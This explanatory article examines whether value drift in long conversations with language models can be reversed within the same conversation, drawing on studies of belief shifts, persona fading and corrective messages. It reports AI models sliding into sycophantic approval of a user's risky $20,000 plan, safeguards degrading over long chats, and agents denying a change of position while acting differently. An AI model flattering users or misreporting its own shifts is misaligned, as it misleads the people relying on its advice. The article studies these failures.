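# Is in-context value drift reversible within a single conversation?

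## Background: how a model with fixed weights changes during a conversation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and these weights don't change during a conversation. Yet an assistant can behave quite differently at the end of a long conversation than at its start. Sometimes the priorities behind its answers change too, such as how it weighs honesty against politeness or caution against helpfulness. This change in priorities is called value drift, and the question here is whether more conversation can undo it.

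Suppose a user is writing a first novel. At turn 1 (a turn is one message and its reply), the user pastes in the opening chapter, and the assistant answers that the prose is good but nothing happens in the first ten pages. The user says this hurts. Over the next turns, the user explains how much the book matters, disputes each criticism and warmly thanks the assistant for each compliment. The assistant softens its criticisms, then stops making them. At turn 30, the user asks whether to spend $20,000 of savings on printing 5,000 copies. In a fresh conversation, the same model would warn that a first novel may sell far fewer, but here it calls the plan a brave investment. The assistant put honesty above pleasing the user at turn 1 and now does the opposite, even though the user never asked for flattery on this question.

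### How the model computes a reply

The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is roughly 3.5 English characters long, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given a sequence of tokens, the network returns a probability for every token that could come next. The program that runs the model picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once "all" is appended, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77, even though no weight has changed.

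The context is everything the model reads before its next reply. It usually opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the user normally does not see. Claude's is thousands of tokens long. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the context also includes every earlier message from either side, along with documents, images and the results of any tools the model has called, up to a million tokens on Anthropic's recent models. Most of those models also keep the reasoning they wrote before earlier replies.

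The assistant's own replies are part of this text, so the soft answer at turn 12 is input to turn 13. The model itself stores nothing between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, a developer's program sends the whole conversation again with each request, and the model computes the next reply from that. A developer can also write the earlier assistant messages by hand, and the model will continue from them in the same way, so an experimenter can construct a conversation with the drift they want to study.

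Inside the network each token starts out as a list of numbers, and layer after layer revises the list in the light of the surrounding text. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. O'Connor (2025), in *Transformers (II)*, a set of lecture slides, uses the word "bank" to show why the revision matters: only neighbours such as "pond" settle that it means the edge of the water and has nothing to do with money. The step that lets one token draw on another is attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, gives the formula:

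$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For each token, the network computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. "Value" here is a technical term, unrelated to values like honesty or kindness. To update a token, the network multiplies that token's query with the key of every token it may draw on, which gives a score for how well each pair matches. It divides the scores by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, to keep them in a workable range. The softmax function then turns them into positive shares that add up to one, and the token receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its share.

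Attention shares add up to one, so each new token reduces the share left for the old ones. If all tokens scored alike, a 50-token instruction at the top would hold 10% of the attention in a context of 500 tokens and 0.25% in a context of 20,000. In practice, scores differ widely, and a trained network can pick one old sentence out of a long text, so length alone need not make an early instruction ineffective. But in the standard formula, an old token's share never falls to exactly zero, so the flattering turns enter into the computation of later replies, if only slightly, as long as they stay in the context.

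In chat models, information also passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a message at turn 31 leaves every activation from turns 1 to 30 unchanged. Providers save computation by storing the activations for the early part of a conversation and reusing them, and Anthropic notes that adding a system instruction at the end of the history leaves the stored part valid. A correction can therefore change only how the tokens after it draw on the earlier turns.

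In the last step, the program samples from a probability distribution, so the same context can produce different replies. Anthropic warns that this can happen even at temperature 0, the setting that is meant to make the model choose its most probable tokens. Drift is a change in how probable a given kind of answer is, so one flattering answer at turn 30 is only weak evidence of it, and measuring it takes repeated samples.

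### Changing the weights and changing the context

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The training program compares the network's predictions with the text it should produce and adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. Companies use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. In a later stage, preference alignment, they train the model towards responses that judges ranked higher and away from those they ranked lower. Much of the assistant's honesty at turn 1 comes from this sort of training. If its maker fine-tuned it on thousands of flattering replies, the flattery could appear in every user's later conversations until somebody trained the model again or restored a saved copy of the old weights.

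In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the context, without any change to the weights. Only the context and the activations differ, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, and whatever the model learned is gone when the conversation ends. The change also doesn't carry over to other conversations, so the novelist's neighbour, who opens a chat with the same model at the same minute, still gets the honest assistant.

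The expression $p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ denotes the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ after an earlier conversation $c$. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$, while a conversation lengthens $c$. On this picture, the weights contain a rule that maps contexts to behaviour, and the same rule produces the frank answer at turn 1 and the flattering one at turn 30, without the user having turned down a single setting for honesty in the weights.

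However, a new chat does not always start with an empty context $c$. Some assistants have a memory that carries notes from one conversation into the next, which adds to $c$ without changing the weights. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a narrow version called "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern.

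### Do long conversations really have this effect?

The novelist example is invented, but the pattern is real. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its example was a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages eventually gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened. In May 2026, it reported that new training and policies had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, on internal tests of difficult cases. Developers can therefore make the problem less frequent through training, but that leaves open what to do about a conversation that has already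 gone wrong.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) tested models by asking them a question, having them work through a task that filled up the context, and then asking the question again. One task was a debate with another model over moral dilemmas and over whether to comply with safety-related requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. Their actions, which the researchers judged from the options or tools the models picked, shifted in about 40% of cases for both. Even without a debate, Grok 4 shifted on 27.2% of political questions after only reading long texts by political and historical figures.

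These figures describe beliefs and stances. Some of the moral dilemmas come close to values, but a model that changes its position after a good argument has not necessarily drifted in a worrying way. *Model vs. User* (2026) examines values more directly by tracking how strongly an assistant's replies express one value over another, for example power over universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone). Even when the experimenters did not try to steer the assistant, its replies expressed the model's own leaning strongly at first, then more mildly over later turns, shifting in the direction the user was pulling. The novelist example follows roughly the same pattern, though it also involves hurt feelings.

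### Why undoing it is a real question

No weight has changed, so removing the thirty turns restores the assistant. Starting a new conversation with no memory attached does this. Whether drift can be reversed within the conversation still matters, because starting over is not always possible and can have drawbacks.

Removing earlier context to undo drift is often impossible, or means losing useful work. A user in a chat window can usually only add to the conversation or start again. For someone writing a novel, starting again would lose the plot outline, the characters and every decision about chapter four. The loss is greater still for an agent, a model that acts by calling other programs, such as a search engine or a calendar. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual loop, in which the model reasons about the task, acts and observes the result, and all of this history becomes context for the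 next round. An agent that has spent three hours on a software fault holds in its context what it has tried and what failed, so deleting that context to remove the drift would also delete the work.

Developers can change the context more freely because their own programs assemble it. They can cut or rewrite old turns, or have the provider's server replace early turns with a summary once the conversation nears the size limit, which Anthropic calls compaction. On recent Claude models, they can also insert a system instruction mid-conversation, and Anthropic gives it the same authority as the original system prompt. Inserting an instruction only adds text and leaves the earlier turns in place.

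The hard case is when the old turns stay in the context. Suppose the user notices the drift and writes at turn 31, "Stop flattering me. Be as blunt as you were at the start." Call this message $r$. The question is whether the answer about the $20,000, now drawn from $p_\theta(y \mid x, c, r)$, is the one the model would have given without $c$ or $r$. Stricter and looser versions of this question need separate treatment. It might be the same answer, since the same weights can still produce frank behaviour and a clear request may be enough to bring it out. But the model might also turn blunt about the novel and stay indulgent about the money, become harsher than it ever was, or be frank for three turns and then slide back.

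It is not obvious what a correction should target. Geng and colleagues tried blanking out the sentences closest in meaning to the questions they later asked, up to 200 per topic, but the shifts did not consistently shrink. When Grok 4 read conservative texts, 90% of its answers shifted both with the full text and with the 200 sentences blanked out. The test was small, with six texts and ten topics, but it suggests that the general framing of a long text can cause the shift, in which case there may be no single statement for a later message to retract. The researchers measured the shifts immediately and left for future studies how long they last and whether later interaction can counteract them.

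*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for a wide range of current designs, some change to the weights would have the same effect on the next token as the context has. The model never keeps this change, which differs from token to token and has to be recalculated each time from whatever text the context then contains. A line of protest after thirty turns of flattery therefore enters the calculation too. This weakens the pessimistic argument that one line would do little because the thirty turns might act on the model much as fine-tuning on flattery would.

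## What counts as value drift in a conversation

Judging whether a correction has restored the novelist's assistant requires knowing what the conversation changed. The assistant became warmer, softened its criticism, and approved a plan it would otherwise have warned against, but only some of these changes concern values.

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) describes values as abstract principles that hold across situations and guide trade-offs when norms or incentives conflict. A single odd answer is therefore poor evidence about a value, and the best evidence comes from questions where following one value means giving up another. A language model's effective values are the priorities that its judgements and choices show in a given context, whether or not it holds values the way a person does. Value drift is a change in effective values during a conversation, on questions not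 covered by a legitimate request for a change.

To measure drift, an experimenter can write a set $Q$ of questions on which a value $v$ competes with some other value, and ask each question both with the earlier conversation $c$ in the context and without it. The answers without it are the clean-context baseline. If $p_\theta(v \mid x, c)$ is the probability that the model's answer to question $x$ puts $v$ first, the drift on $v$ is the average difference:

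$$D_v(c)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\left[p_\theta(v\mid x,c)-p_\theta(v\mid x)\right]$$

If the assistant puts honesty before pleasing the user in 90% of fresh answers and in 60% of answers after the thirty turns, the drift on honesty is −0.3. The average keeps the direction of the change, though movements in opposite directions can cancel out. Many studies instead count flipped answers, but this also includes changes due to chance. A model that chooses option A 80% of the time in both contexts will give different answers in 32% of before-and-after pairs without having drifted.

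### Changes that resemble drift

Suppose the novelist shows the assistant signed orders for 4,800 copies. The assistant should then stop warning against printing 5,000, because the facts have changed while its priorities have stayed the same. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models given a run of biased coin flips revised their predictions broadly as probability theory prescribes, which is only a change of belief. An experimenter can rule out such changes by writing the relevant facts into the question, so that the model has them in both contexts. Belief changes are harder to rule out when a user offers no evidence and simply sounds certain. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues classify how users express beliefs, including tone and markers of certainty, because a model should sometimes accept what the user believes and sometimes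 keep to what it knows, and the wording alone may affect which it does.

Many other changes happen because the user asked for them. A narrator who lies in a scene the user wanted told by a swindler isn't drift, and neither is giving fewer caveats on request. It would be drift if the swindler's contempt for honesty carried over into the assistant's advice about the user's savings after the scene had ended. The word "legitimate" in the definition excludes some requests. Users can choose how harsh the feedback on their own book should be, but they can't authorise the assistant to help deceive the printer. If the assistant agrees to that after forty turns of pressure, it has drifted, even though the user asked for it. Two researchers who apply different rules about which requests are legitimate could classify the same shift differently.

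Some papers use "drift" to mean a lapse in following an instruction. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B had to keep to fixed constraints, including a word limit, as conflicting style requests accumulated. It exceeded the limit at turns 2 and 3, then complied at turn 4 after a reminder. Nothing in this example suggests that the model had come to give brevity a lower priority in general. A change of tone is equally weak evidence of value drift, since an assistant can start using exclamation marks, even three at a time, and still warn that the $20,000 will probably be lost.

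Long contexts can also make a model worse at its work. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds with seven models. When the dialogues consisted of ordinary tasks, answers to general instructions got worse in the later rounds, even when the models had no assigned character and the dialogues were well within the length they could process. Bad advice about the savings might therefore come from an overlooked detail rather than from value drift. Control questions with one right answer and no trade-off would help to tell the two apart.

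### Shifts after debate and reading

Geng and colleagues tested a model twice. Each time, the model chose between two opposing statements, rated its agreement from 0 to 100, and made a decision or took an action that showed which side it was on. Between the tests, it spent up to ten rounds debating another model or listening to one that tried to persuade it, read up to 80,000 words of a political text, or researched that text on the web.

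One dilemma concerned street artists who had a permit to assemble but lacked one for loudspeakers and projections because of a backlog at city hall. The experimenters measured the model's stated belief by asking whether the city should let the artists perform. They measured its behaviour by casting it as a city official, asking what it would decide, and having another model, GPT-5-mini, judge which side the decision supported. On political topics, the model could act through simulated tools. In one scenario, it worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny each applicant.

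The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that shifted, followed by the percentage of behaviours. All six models date from 2025.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
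| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5's 54.7% is not the rate to expect on ordinary questions, because the experimenters picked safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused, and moral dilemmas on which models disagreed. Claude often refused the safety requests, which according to Geng and colleagues made it more likely to convince its partner that a request was harmful, so some of GPT-5's shifts were probably towards caution and not for the worse. Still, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points away from its initial side on the 0-to-100 scale after a debate, which is too much for a model that was only switching between two options it found equally good.

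Grok 4 shifted an average of 27.2% of its answers across all fourteen texts, seven conservative and seven progressive, although the paper's abstract attributes that figure to texts from the opposing position. The conservative texts shifted about 34% of its answers and the progressive ones about 20%. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Jiayi Geng, one of the study's first authors, reports that models moved toward what they had read, which chance alone would not produce.

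The figures for behaviour are harder to interpret. Whole books changed far more stated beliefs than web research did, yet behaviour changed at nearly the same rate after both (10.1% and 9.9% for GPT-5, 25.6% and 23.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Perhaps slight exposure is enough to change what a model does, or the rates might consist largely of ordinary variation between runs. Only repeating the tasks in a fresh context would settle this. The evidence is clearer for Grok 4, whose behaviour changed on 59% to 70% of tasks after four of the conservative texts and on no more than 23.1% after any progressive text. Some actions are also weak evidence of a value. At the border checkpoint, a model denied entry to an applicant whose documents were missing, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, though an official who favoured open borders might have done the same.

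When the experimenters varied one-sided persuasion of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet from two to ten rounds, most of the shift in stated beliefs appeared early, while the shift in behaviour kept growing. A user who notices at turn 5 that the assistant talks differently may therefore catch the problem before its behaviour has fully shifted. A correction at turn 30 has more drift to reverse than one at turn 5, even if the assistant sounds the same at both points. Testing either correction would take a fourth stage, which the study did not have, where the experimenter adds the correction and asks the same questions again.

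### Good arguments and empty declarations

A model in these debates can change its verdict because it learned something or because its priorities changed. If a debating partner points out that the artists' earlier events led to jostling beside a bus lane, and the model then sides with the city, it has applied its old priorities to a new fact. If the partner convinces it that free expression deserves less weight against public order, its priorities have changed, perhaps for good reasons. Under the definition, a new verdict on the street artists doesn't count as drift, because arguing openly for a position is a legitimate request to reconsider it, but a new verdict on a school newspaper that nobody mentioned does.

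This is awkward because a consistent reasoner who accepts a general argument about free expression ought to apply it to school newspapers too. One way to check whether the argument alone explains the model's new verdict is to present it by itself in a fresh context. If the model changes its verdict at once, the reasons were sufficient, but if it does so only after ten rounds of pressure, something besides the reasons moved it.

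Geng and colleagues did not run this check, but they did compare persuasion techniques. Relevant facts shifted 72.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs, and appeals to respected people who supposedly agreed shifted 64.4%. An endorsement is a poor reason to change one's mind about a moral dilemma, so much of GPT-5's movement does not look like a response to good arguments. Claude 4 Sonnet showed a larger gap, with 27.2% for facts and 15.1% for endorsements. Still, a shift can be an improvement whatever caused it. In an article for AIhub, Geng leaves open which beliefs should change over a long interaction and which should stay fixed. "Value drift" means a change that somebody may want to reverse, whether or not they should.

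The other hard case is a model that announces new values but acts on the old ones. Suppose the novelist persuades the assistant to declare that kindness matters more than candour, but it still advises against spending the $20,000. Its effective values have hardly changed, because they lie in how it judges and chooses in particular cases, and a general declaration is weak evidence of either. The reverse case, in which the assistant promises to be honest from now on and then praises the plan again, is more worrying for anyone trying to repair a conversation. Geng warns of something similar in agents, which can deny that their position has changed while using their tools differently.

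*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. Stated preferences are the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences are its decisions in concrete scenarios. The two can differ before any long conversation has taken place. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, then checked the resulting rankings against the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The agreement depended heavily on which answers the models could give. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons. When the dilemmas offered these options too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they often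 declined to choose.

A mismatch between words and actions at turn 30 therefore does not prove drift. The experimenter has to compare the model's statements with its statements in a clean context, and its actions with its actions there. Forced choices between two options, which Geng and colleagues also used, can make a nearly indifferent model seem to have held firm priorities and then abandoned them. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt. This did not reliably make its choices match the ranking, and for the Claude models the match got worse. Having an assistant recite its values may therefore be an unreliable way to change what it does, at least when many values are involved.

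### Why simulated societies show so little drift

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) reports drift in only a few percent of the characters in its simulated societies. The study created about 1,200 characters from respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each character had a biography, a way of arguing and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival and security to an emphasis on self-expression. Three models played these characters in 3,895 conversations on topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. Under the study's strict measure, 1.9% of characters drifted with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma 4 E4B. A more lenient measure gave 0.8% to 2.4%.

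These numbers and GPT-5's 54.7% measure different things. Geng and colleagues counted individual answers, while Atif and colleagues had a model judge rate each character's overall outlook on five-point scales and counted a character as changed only if its ratings moved enough. A character could reverse its opinion on water limits and retirement and still count as stable. The comparison also set the first two conversations against the complete history, which includes those two. Each character had about six conversations, so about a third of the "after" material was also "before" material, which pulls the results towards no change. The judge's agreement with human annotators was also only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

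The context also differed, because a character carried a structured summary from one conversation to the next instead of the full text of earlier arguments. That is closer to an assistant with a memory feature than to thirty unbroken turns. The study did not set out to measure drift within a single long conversation, and its low rates are compatible with large drift there.

Its main finding is that more than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10.3% of characters were assigned a combination of traditional and survival values, but 37.2% expressed it at the end. Only 3.9% of characters drifted, so most of that distortion must have been there from the beginning. Using the assigned profile as the baseline would have shown massive drift where the models had mostly never adopted the profile. For the same reason,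 the baseline for the novelist's assistant has to be how the model answers in a clean context, not how its maker says it should.

### Away from the default and back to it

A model's trained default is how it behaves without special instructions. The novelist's assistant moved away from its default, but a model can also start out behaving differently because of a prompt and gradually return to its default.

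Kim and colleagues observed this with benevolence. At turn 1, they told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B either to strongly favour it or to strongly reject it, and then asked 100 questions without repeating the instruction. Both effects gradually faded towards neutral. The rejection faded slightly faster, which would fit models that lean towards benevolence by default.

Models also drift away from characters they are assigned. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave seven models eight fictional roles. When asked how to hurt someone, Gemma 3 27B answered in character at the start and flatly refused after 102 rounds. Across the seven models, answers became more like those the same models gave without a role, and this happened faster when the user brought ordinary tasks than when the conversation was about the character. Personality scores also moved toward those of the models without a role, and refusals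 of unsafe requests rose. Larger models held their roles better but still lost some of the character. Most of these measures concern persona rather than values, though the refusals come close to measuring values. The change makes the models worse at role-play but better by the standards of their safety training.

The direction of the drift affects how hard it is to reverse. When the novelist writes "Be as blunt as you were at the start", she is asking for behaviour that training already favours. A user who wants the vampire back is asking for behaviour that training disfavours. *Model vs. User*, which estimates values from a model's activations, similarly finds that when user and assistant pull towards opposite values, the side that matches the model's default usually prevails. A correction that fails to revive a faded character might therefore still reduce flattery, and an easy return to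 the default is weak evidence that an assigned value would return as easily.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, describes a case in which correction had to work against the default. The problem involved identity rather than values, and it began when text was lost rather than as text accumulated. "Paul" was a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Whenever a session resumed, a software fault left Paul's description out of the system prompt, although the conversation history stayed intact. In the experiments, a single automated status check after the loss caused a failure in all ten sessions, and in eight of them the agent treated Paul as somebody else. After a lively exchange with a human, however, the history alone was enough to maintain the Paul persona in all 20 sessions.

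In the original incident, the agent seemed to recover after the user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate". Fraile Navarro repeated the objection in 37 affected sessions, and it restored normal conversation in 13. But when he asked 18 apparently recovered agents in a follow-up test whom he was talking to, only one answered as Paul, while all 17 agents whose system prompt had stayed in place did. Putting the description back into the system prompt restored Paul in all ten sessions.

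## What it means to reverse the drift

Suppose that when the novelist pleads for bluntness at turn 31, she also says she needs a straight answer about the $20,000, and the assistant now advises her against printing 5,000 copies. Whether this has reversed the drift depends on which of at least five meanings of "reverse" we use.

### Five meanings of reversal

Reversing the drift can mean deleting the turns that caused it, which restores exactly the text the model would have answered from without them. It can also mean correcting the model while those turns stay in the conversation. A correction can make the model's most likely answer the same as in a fresh conversation. It can also restore the probabilities, so that the model gives that answer as often as it would in a fresh conversation. The restoration can last over later turns, and it can extend to questions that the correction did not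 mention.

A correction can pass some of these tests and fail others. The figures below are invented and show the chance that the assistant advises against each plan rather than approving it.

| | Printing 5,000 copies | Leaving her job to write a sequel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean context | 90% | 85% |
| After thirty turns | 20% | 25% |
| Right after the correction | 65% | 30% |
| Five turns later | 40% | 25% |

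After the correction, the assistant is again more likely to give a warning about the printing than to approve the plan, but the original probabilities have not returned. It still approves the plan in 35% of replies, compared with 10% in a clean context, and five turns later approval is again the more likely reply. Its answers about leaving her job, which the correction did not mention, have barely changed. A user who asked about the printing only once, right after the correction, would probably get a warning and conclude that the problem was fixed.

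Two different contexts almost never produce exactly equal probabilities, so a test for the same probabilities needs a tolerance. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, studied models that a user had pushed towards a wrong answer $w$ on multiple-choice questions of fact. The hysteresis gap is the probability of $w$ after a repair $r$ minus its probability in a clean context:

$$\Delta = p_\theta(w \mid x, c, r) - p_\theta(w \mid x)$$

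Hysteresis is a physics term for dependence on the past, as when iron stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. If $w$ is approval of the print run, the novelist's gap is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. Shnaidman's strict test allows an average gap of at most 0.025 in either direction and limits the loss of accuracy and the rise in uncertainty. Deleting the history always passed this test, but verbal corrections seldom did. Even an average gap within this limit can hide opposite shifts on individual questions.

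### Choosing the baseline

All of these tests compare the model with its clean-context baseline, which must come from the same model with the same system prompt and settings. A model can be wrong in a clean context too, so matching the baseline doesn't mean its advice is good.

The model's first answer is a poor baseline, though it is natural for the novelist to ask for the bluntness of turn 1. That answer was about the opening chapter, not the money, and it was only one of many replies the model could have given. It is also still in the context, so the model can copy it. If the model repeats that nothing happens in the first ten pages after she has rewritten them, it will sound as it did at turn 1, but it won't have become honest again.

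Another model's behaviour also cannot replace the model's own clean-context behaviour as the baseline. *Drift No More?* measures how far a model's probabilities are from those of GPT-4.1 when both read the same conversation. A small Llama model can move closer to GPT-4.1 without moving closer to its own clean-context behaviour, so a smaller distance does not establish reversal in any of the five meanings.

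It also helps to test the correction alone, in a clean context. Suppose "Be blunt" by itself raises the rate of warnings from 90% to 99%. A rate of 90% after the thirty turns and the correction would then match the baseline only because the push towards harshness cancelled the remaining flattery. The flattery would show again on a question where "Be blunt" has less effect. Shnaidman ran this check on five combinations of model and question set, and the reset message without the history left an average gap of only −0.003.

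### The same last message after different histories

Two conversations can end with the same message and still lead to different answers, which is called path dependence. In the notation used so far, $p_\theta(y \mid x, c_1, r)$ differs from $p_\theta(y \mid x, c_2, r)$ even though the question $x$ and the last message $r$ are the same. For example, if the novelist's neighbour has spent thirty turns on plot structure and then sends the same request for bluntness, he may get a franker answer than she does.

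Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested this with facts. They checked that a model knew a fact, pressed a false alternative on it until it agreed, and then saved the conversation. For 46 such conversations with the small model Llama 3.2 3B, they repeated the original question word for word after each of four histories. The model answered correctly in 16 cases after the full conversation, 32 after only its original correct exchange, 42 after the question and a neutral acknowledgement, and 41 with no history.

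The difference between 16 and 42 is much too large to be chance, but the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test showed no reliable difference, so path dependence can be strong in one model and hard to detect in another. Leaving the model's own correct answer in the context did not help. The last message told the model to disregard any prior claims, which may have cast doubt on that answer too, though the difference between 32 and 41 could be chance.

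*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying values because it covers refusals of harmful requests and sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) as well as factual errors. In most of its conversations, each question resembled the one before, which inflates the apparent effect of history because a model would refuse two similar requests for a weapon even in separate chats. A better test in the paper kept the question the same and compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers when its previous reply had or had not shown the behaviour. After a refusal, the model was 17 percentage points more likely to refuse on one set of requests and 5 points more likely on another. The differences were 20 and 13 points for sycophancy and about 3 points for factual errors.

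Drift can be path-dependent and still reversible. Path dependence means that a particular last message did not cancel the difference between two histories, but a better message might cancel it.

### The argument from fixed weights

One argument makes reversal look trivial:

1. A conversation does not change the model's weights.
2. The probabilities of the next reply depend only on the weights and the context.
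3. Deleting the conversation makes the context what it would have been without it.
4. Therefore, after deletion, the model gives every answer with its original probability.

The first two premises hold for an ordinary chat model. The third can fail, for instance if a memory feature has saved a note about the brave investment, or if an agent has written its flattering verdict to a file it will later reread. When all three hold, the conclusion follows, but it shows only that removing the context restores the model exactly.

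Fixed weights do not guarantee that an added message can restore a model's honest behaviour, even though the weights can still produce it. Some message would have to make the model behave as if the conversation had never happened, and there may be no such message. Suppose a model's weights make it praise every plan once the word "brave" has appeared anywhere in the context. Deleting the word would restore its honesty at once, but no added text could. Real models are surely less rigid than this, but experiments would have to show how much less.

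In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched for an addition to the context that would undo the effect of earlier text. They put false facts into the context along with examples that taught the model to accept them, which changed nearly all of its answers. Then they inserted artificial tokens before the question and tuned them to bring the model's probabilities as close as possible to those it gave without the false text. With Llama 3.1 8B, one to ten of these tokens restored the original answer in 82% to 85% of cases on average. The false text was still in the context, so an addition can largely override it.

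The artificial tokens were lists of numbers that correspond to no word, so a user cannot type them. When the researchers replaced them with the best real tokens they could find, the success rate for Llama fell below 1%. Success rates for two older models reached 79% and 73%, often thanks to a marker that signals the start of a new text. The search covered only short strings of tokens, so an explanation in ordinary sentences might still work where these strings failed. The artificial tokens also changed about 9% of Llama's answers when there was no false text to override.

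### The argument from retained text

The opposite argument concludes that only deletion can reverse drift:

1. A correction that only adds text leaves the old turns in the context.
2. The old turns enter into the computation of every later reply.
3. The model's internal state therefore differs from its state in a clean context.
4. A different internal state means different behaviour.
5. Therefore, no added text can restore the original behaviour.

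A mathematical proof supports the third step. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard transformers, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability one. The proof assumes that training starts from random weights and that the network's components are smooth functions. The researchers found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models, and they could reconstruct a prompt word for word from the activations at all its positions. The flattery in turn 12 therefore still makes a difference to the activations at turn 31, whatever the novelist writes in between.

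But the same theorem applies to a prompt with one extra comma. A different internal state can mean that the assistant warns against the printing in 89.99% of replies instead of 90%, which nobody would call a failure to recover. The fourth premise is therefore false for any practical purpose. The argument rules out perfect equality but leaves open whether a correction can restore the same answer, or the same probabilities within a tolerance.

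Experiments can measure how much the retained text matters. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models in dialogues about tasks such as hotel bookings, where a user names one value and later replaces it with another. A simple classifier could still identify the old value from the activations at its original mention in 87% to 90% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. To test whether the models used the old value, the researchers hid its mention and recorded the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two values. Hiding the mention lowered the value's log-odds by an average of 14.66 while the value still applied, and by 6.31 after the user had replaced it.

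A superseded value thus loses much of its influence, but the remaining 6.31 still multiplies the odds by about 550. This can change the answer when the new value has only a narrow lead. If the new value leads by 10 with the old mention in view, it is about 22,000 times likelier, and the old mention makes no practical difference. Real models did not always keep a safe lead. In pairs of dialogues that differed only in a final cue about which value applied, Llama 70B chose correctly in both dialogues for 72% of pairs and Qwen 7B for 3%.

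The advantage of an update also shrank with time. At first, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four showed no reliable difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. Corrections of values may not behave like changes to a booking, but if they do, the novelist's correction may work at turn 31 and fade by turn 35.

Earlier text may still influence a model that has been explicitly warned about it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received a wrong draft solution to a reasoning problem, with a clear statement that it was wrong and advice not to copy it. They still did substantially worse than models that saw no draft. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24, their attempts also stayed closer in structure to the wrong draft.

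### When a full return would be a mistake

If the novelist had shown the assistant her signed orders for 4,800 copies at turn 20, the assistant would have to ignore the best reason for going ahead to return fully to its clean-context baseline.

Dutta and colleagues tested a repair that undoes genuine corrections as well as drift. Whenever a model changed its answer, their program asked it the question twice in fresh contexts, in different words, and kept the answer if both agreed. On 200 test cases, this cut the number of persisting false answers from two to none. But on 200 other cases where the user had made a genuine correction, the number of right answers fell from 163 to none, because the fresh contexts left out the evidence along with the pressure.

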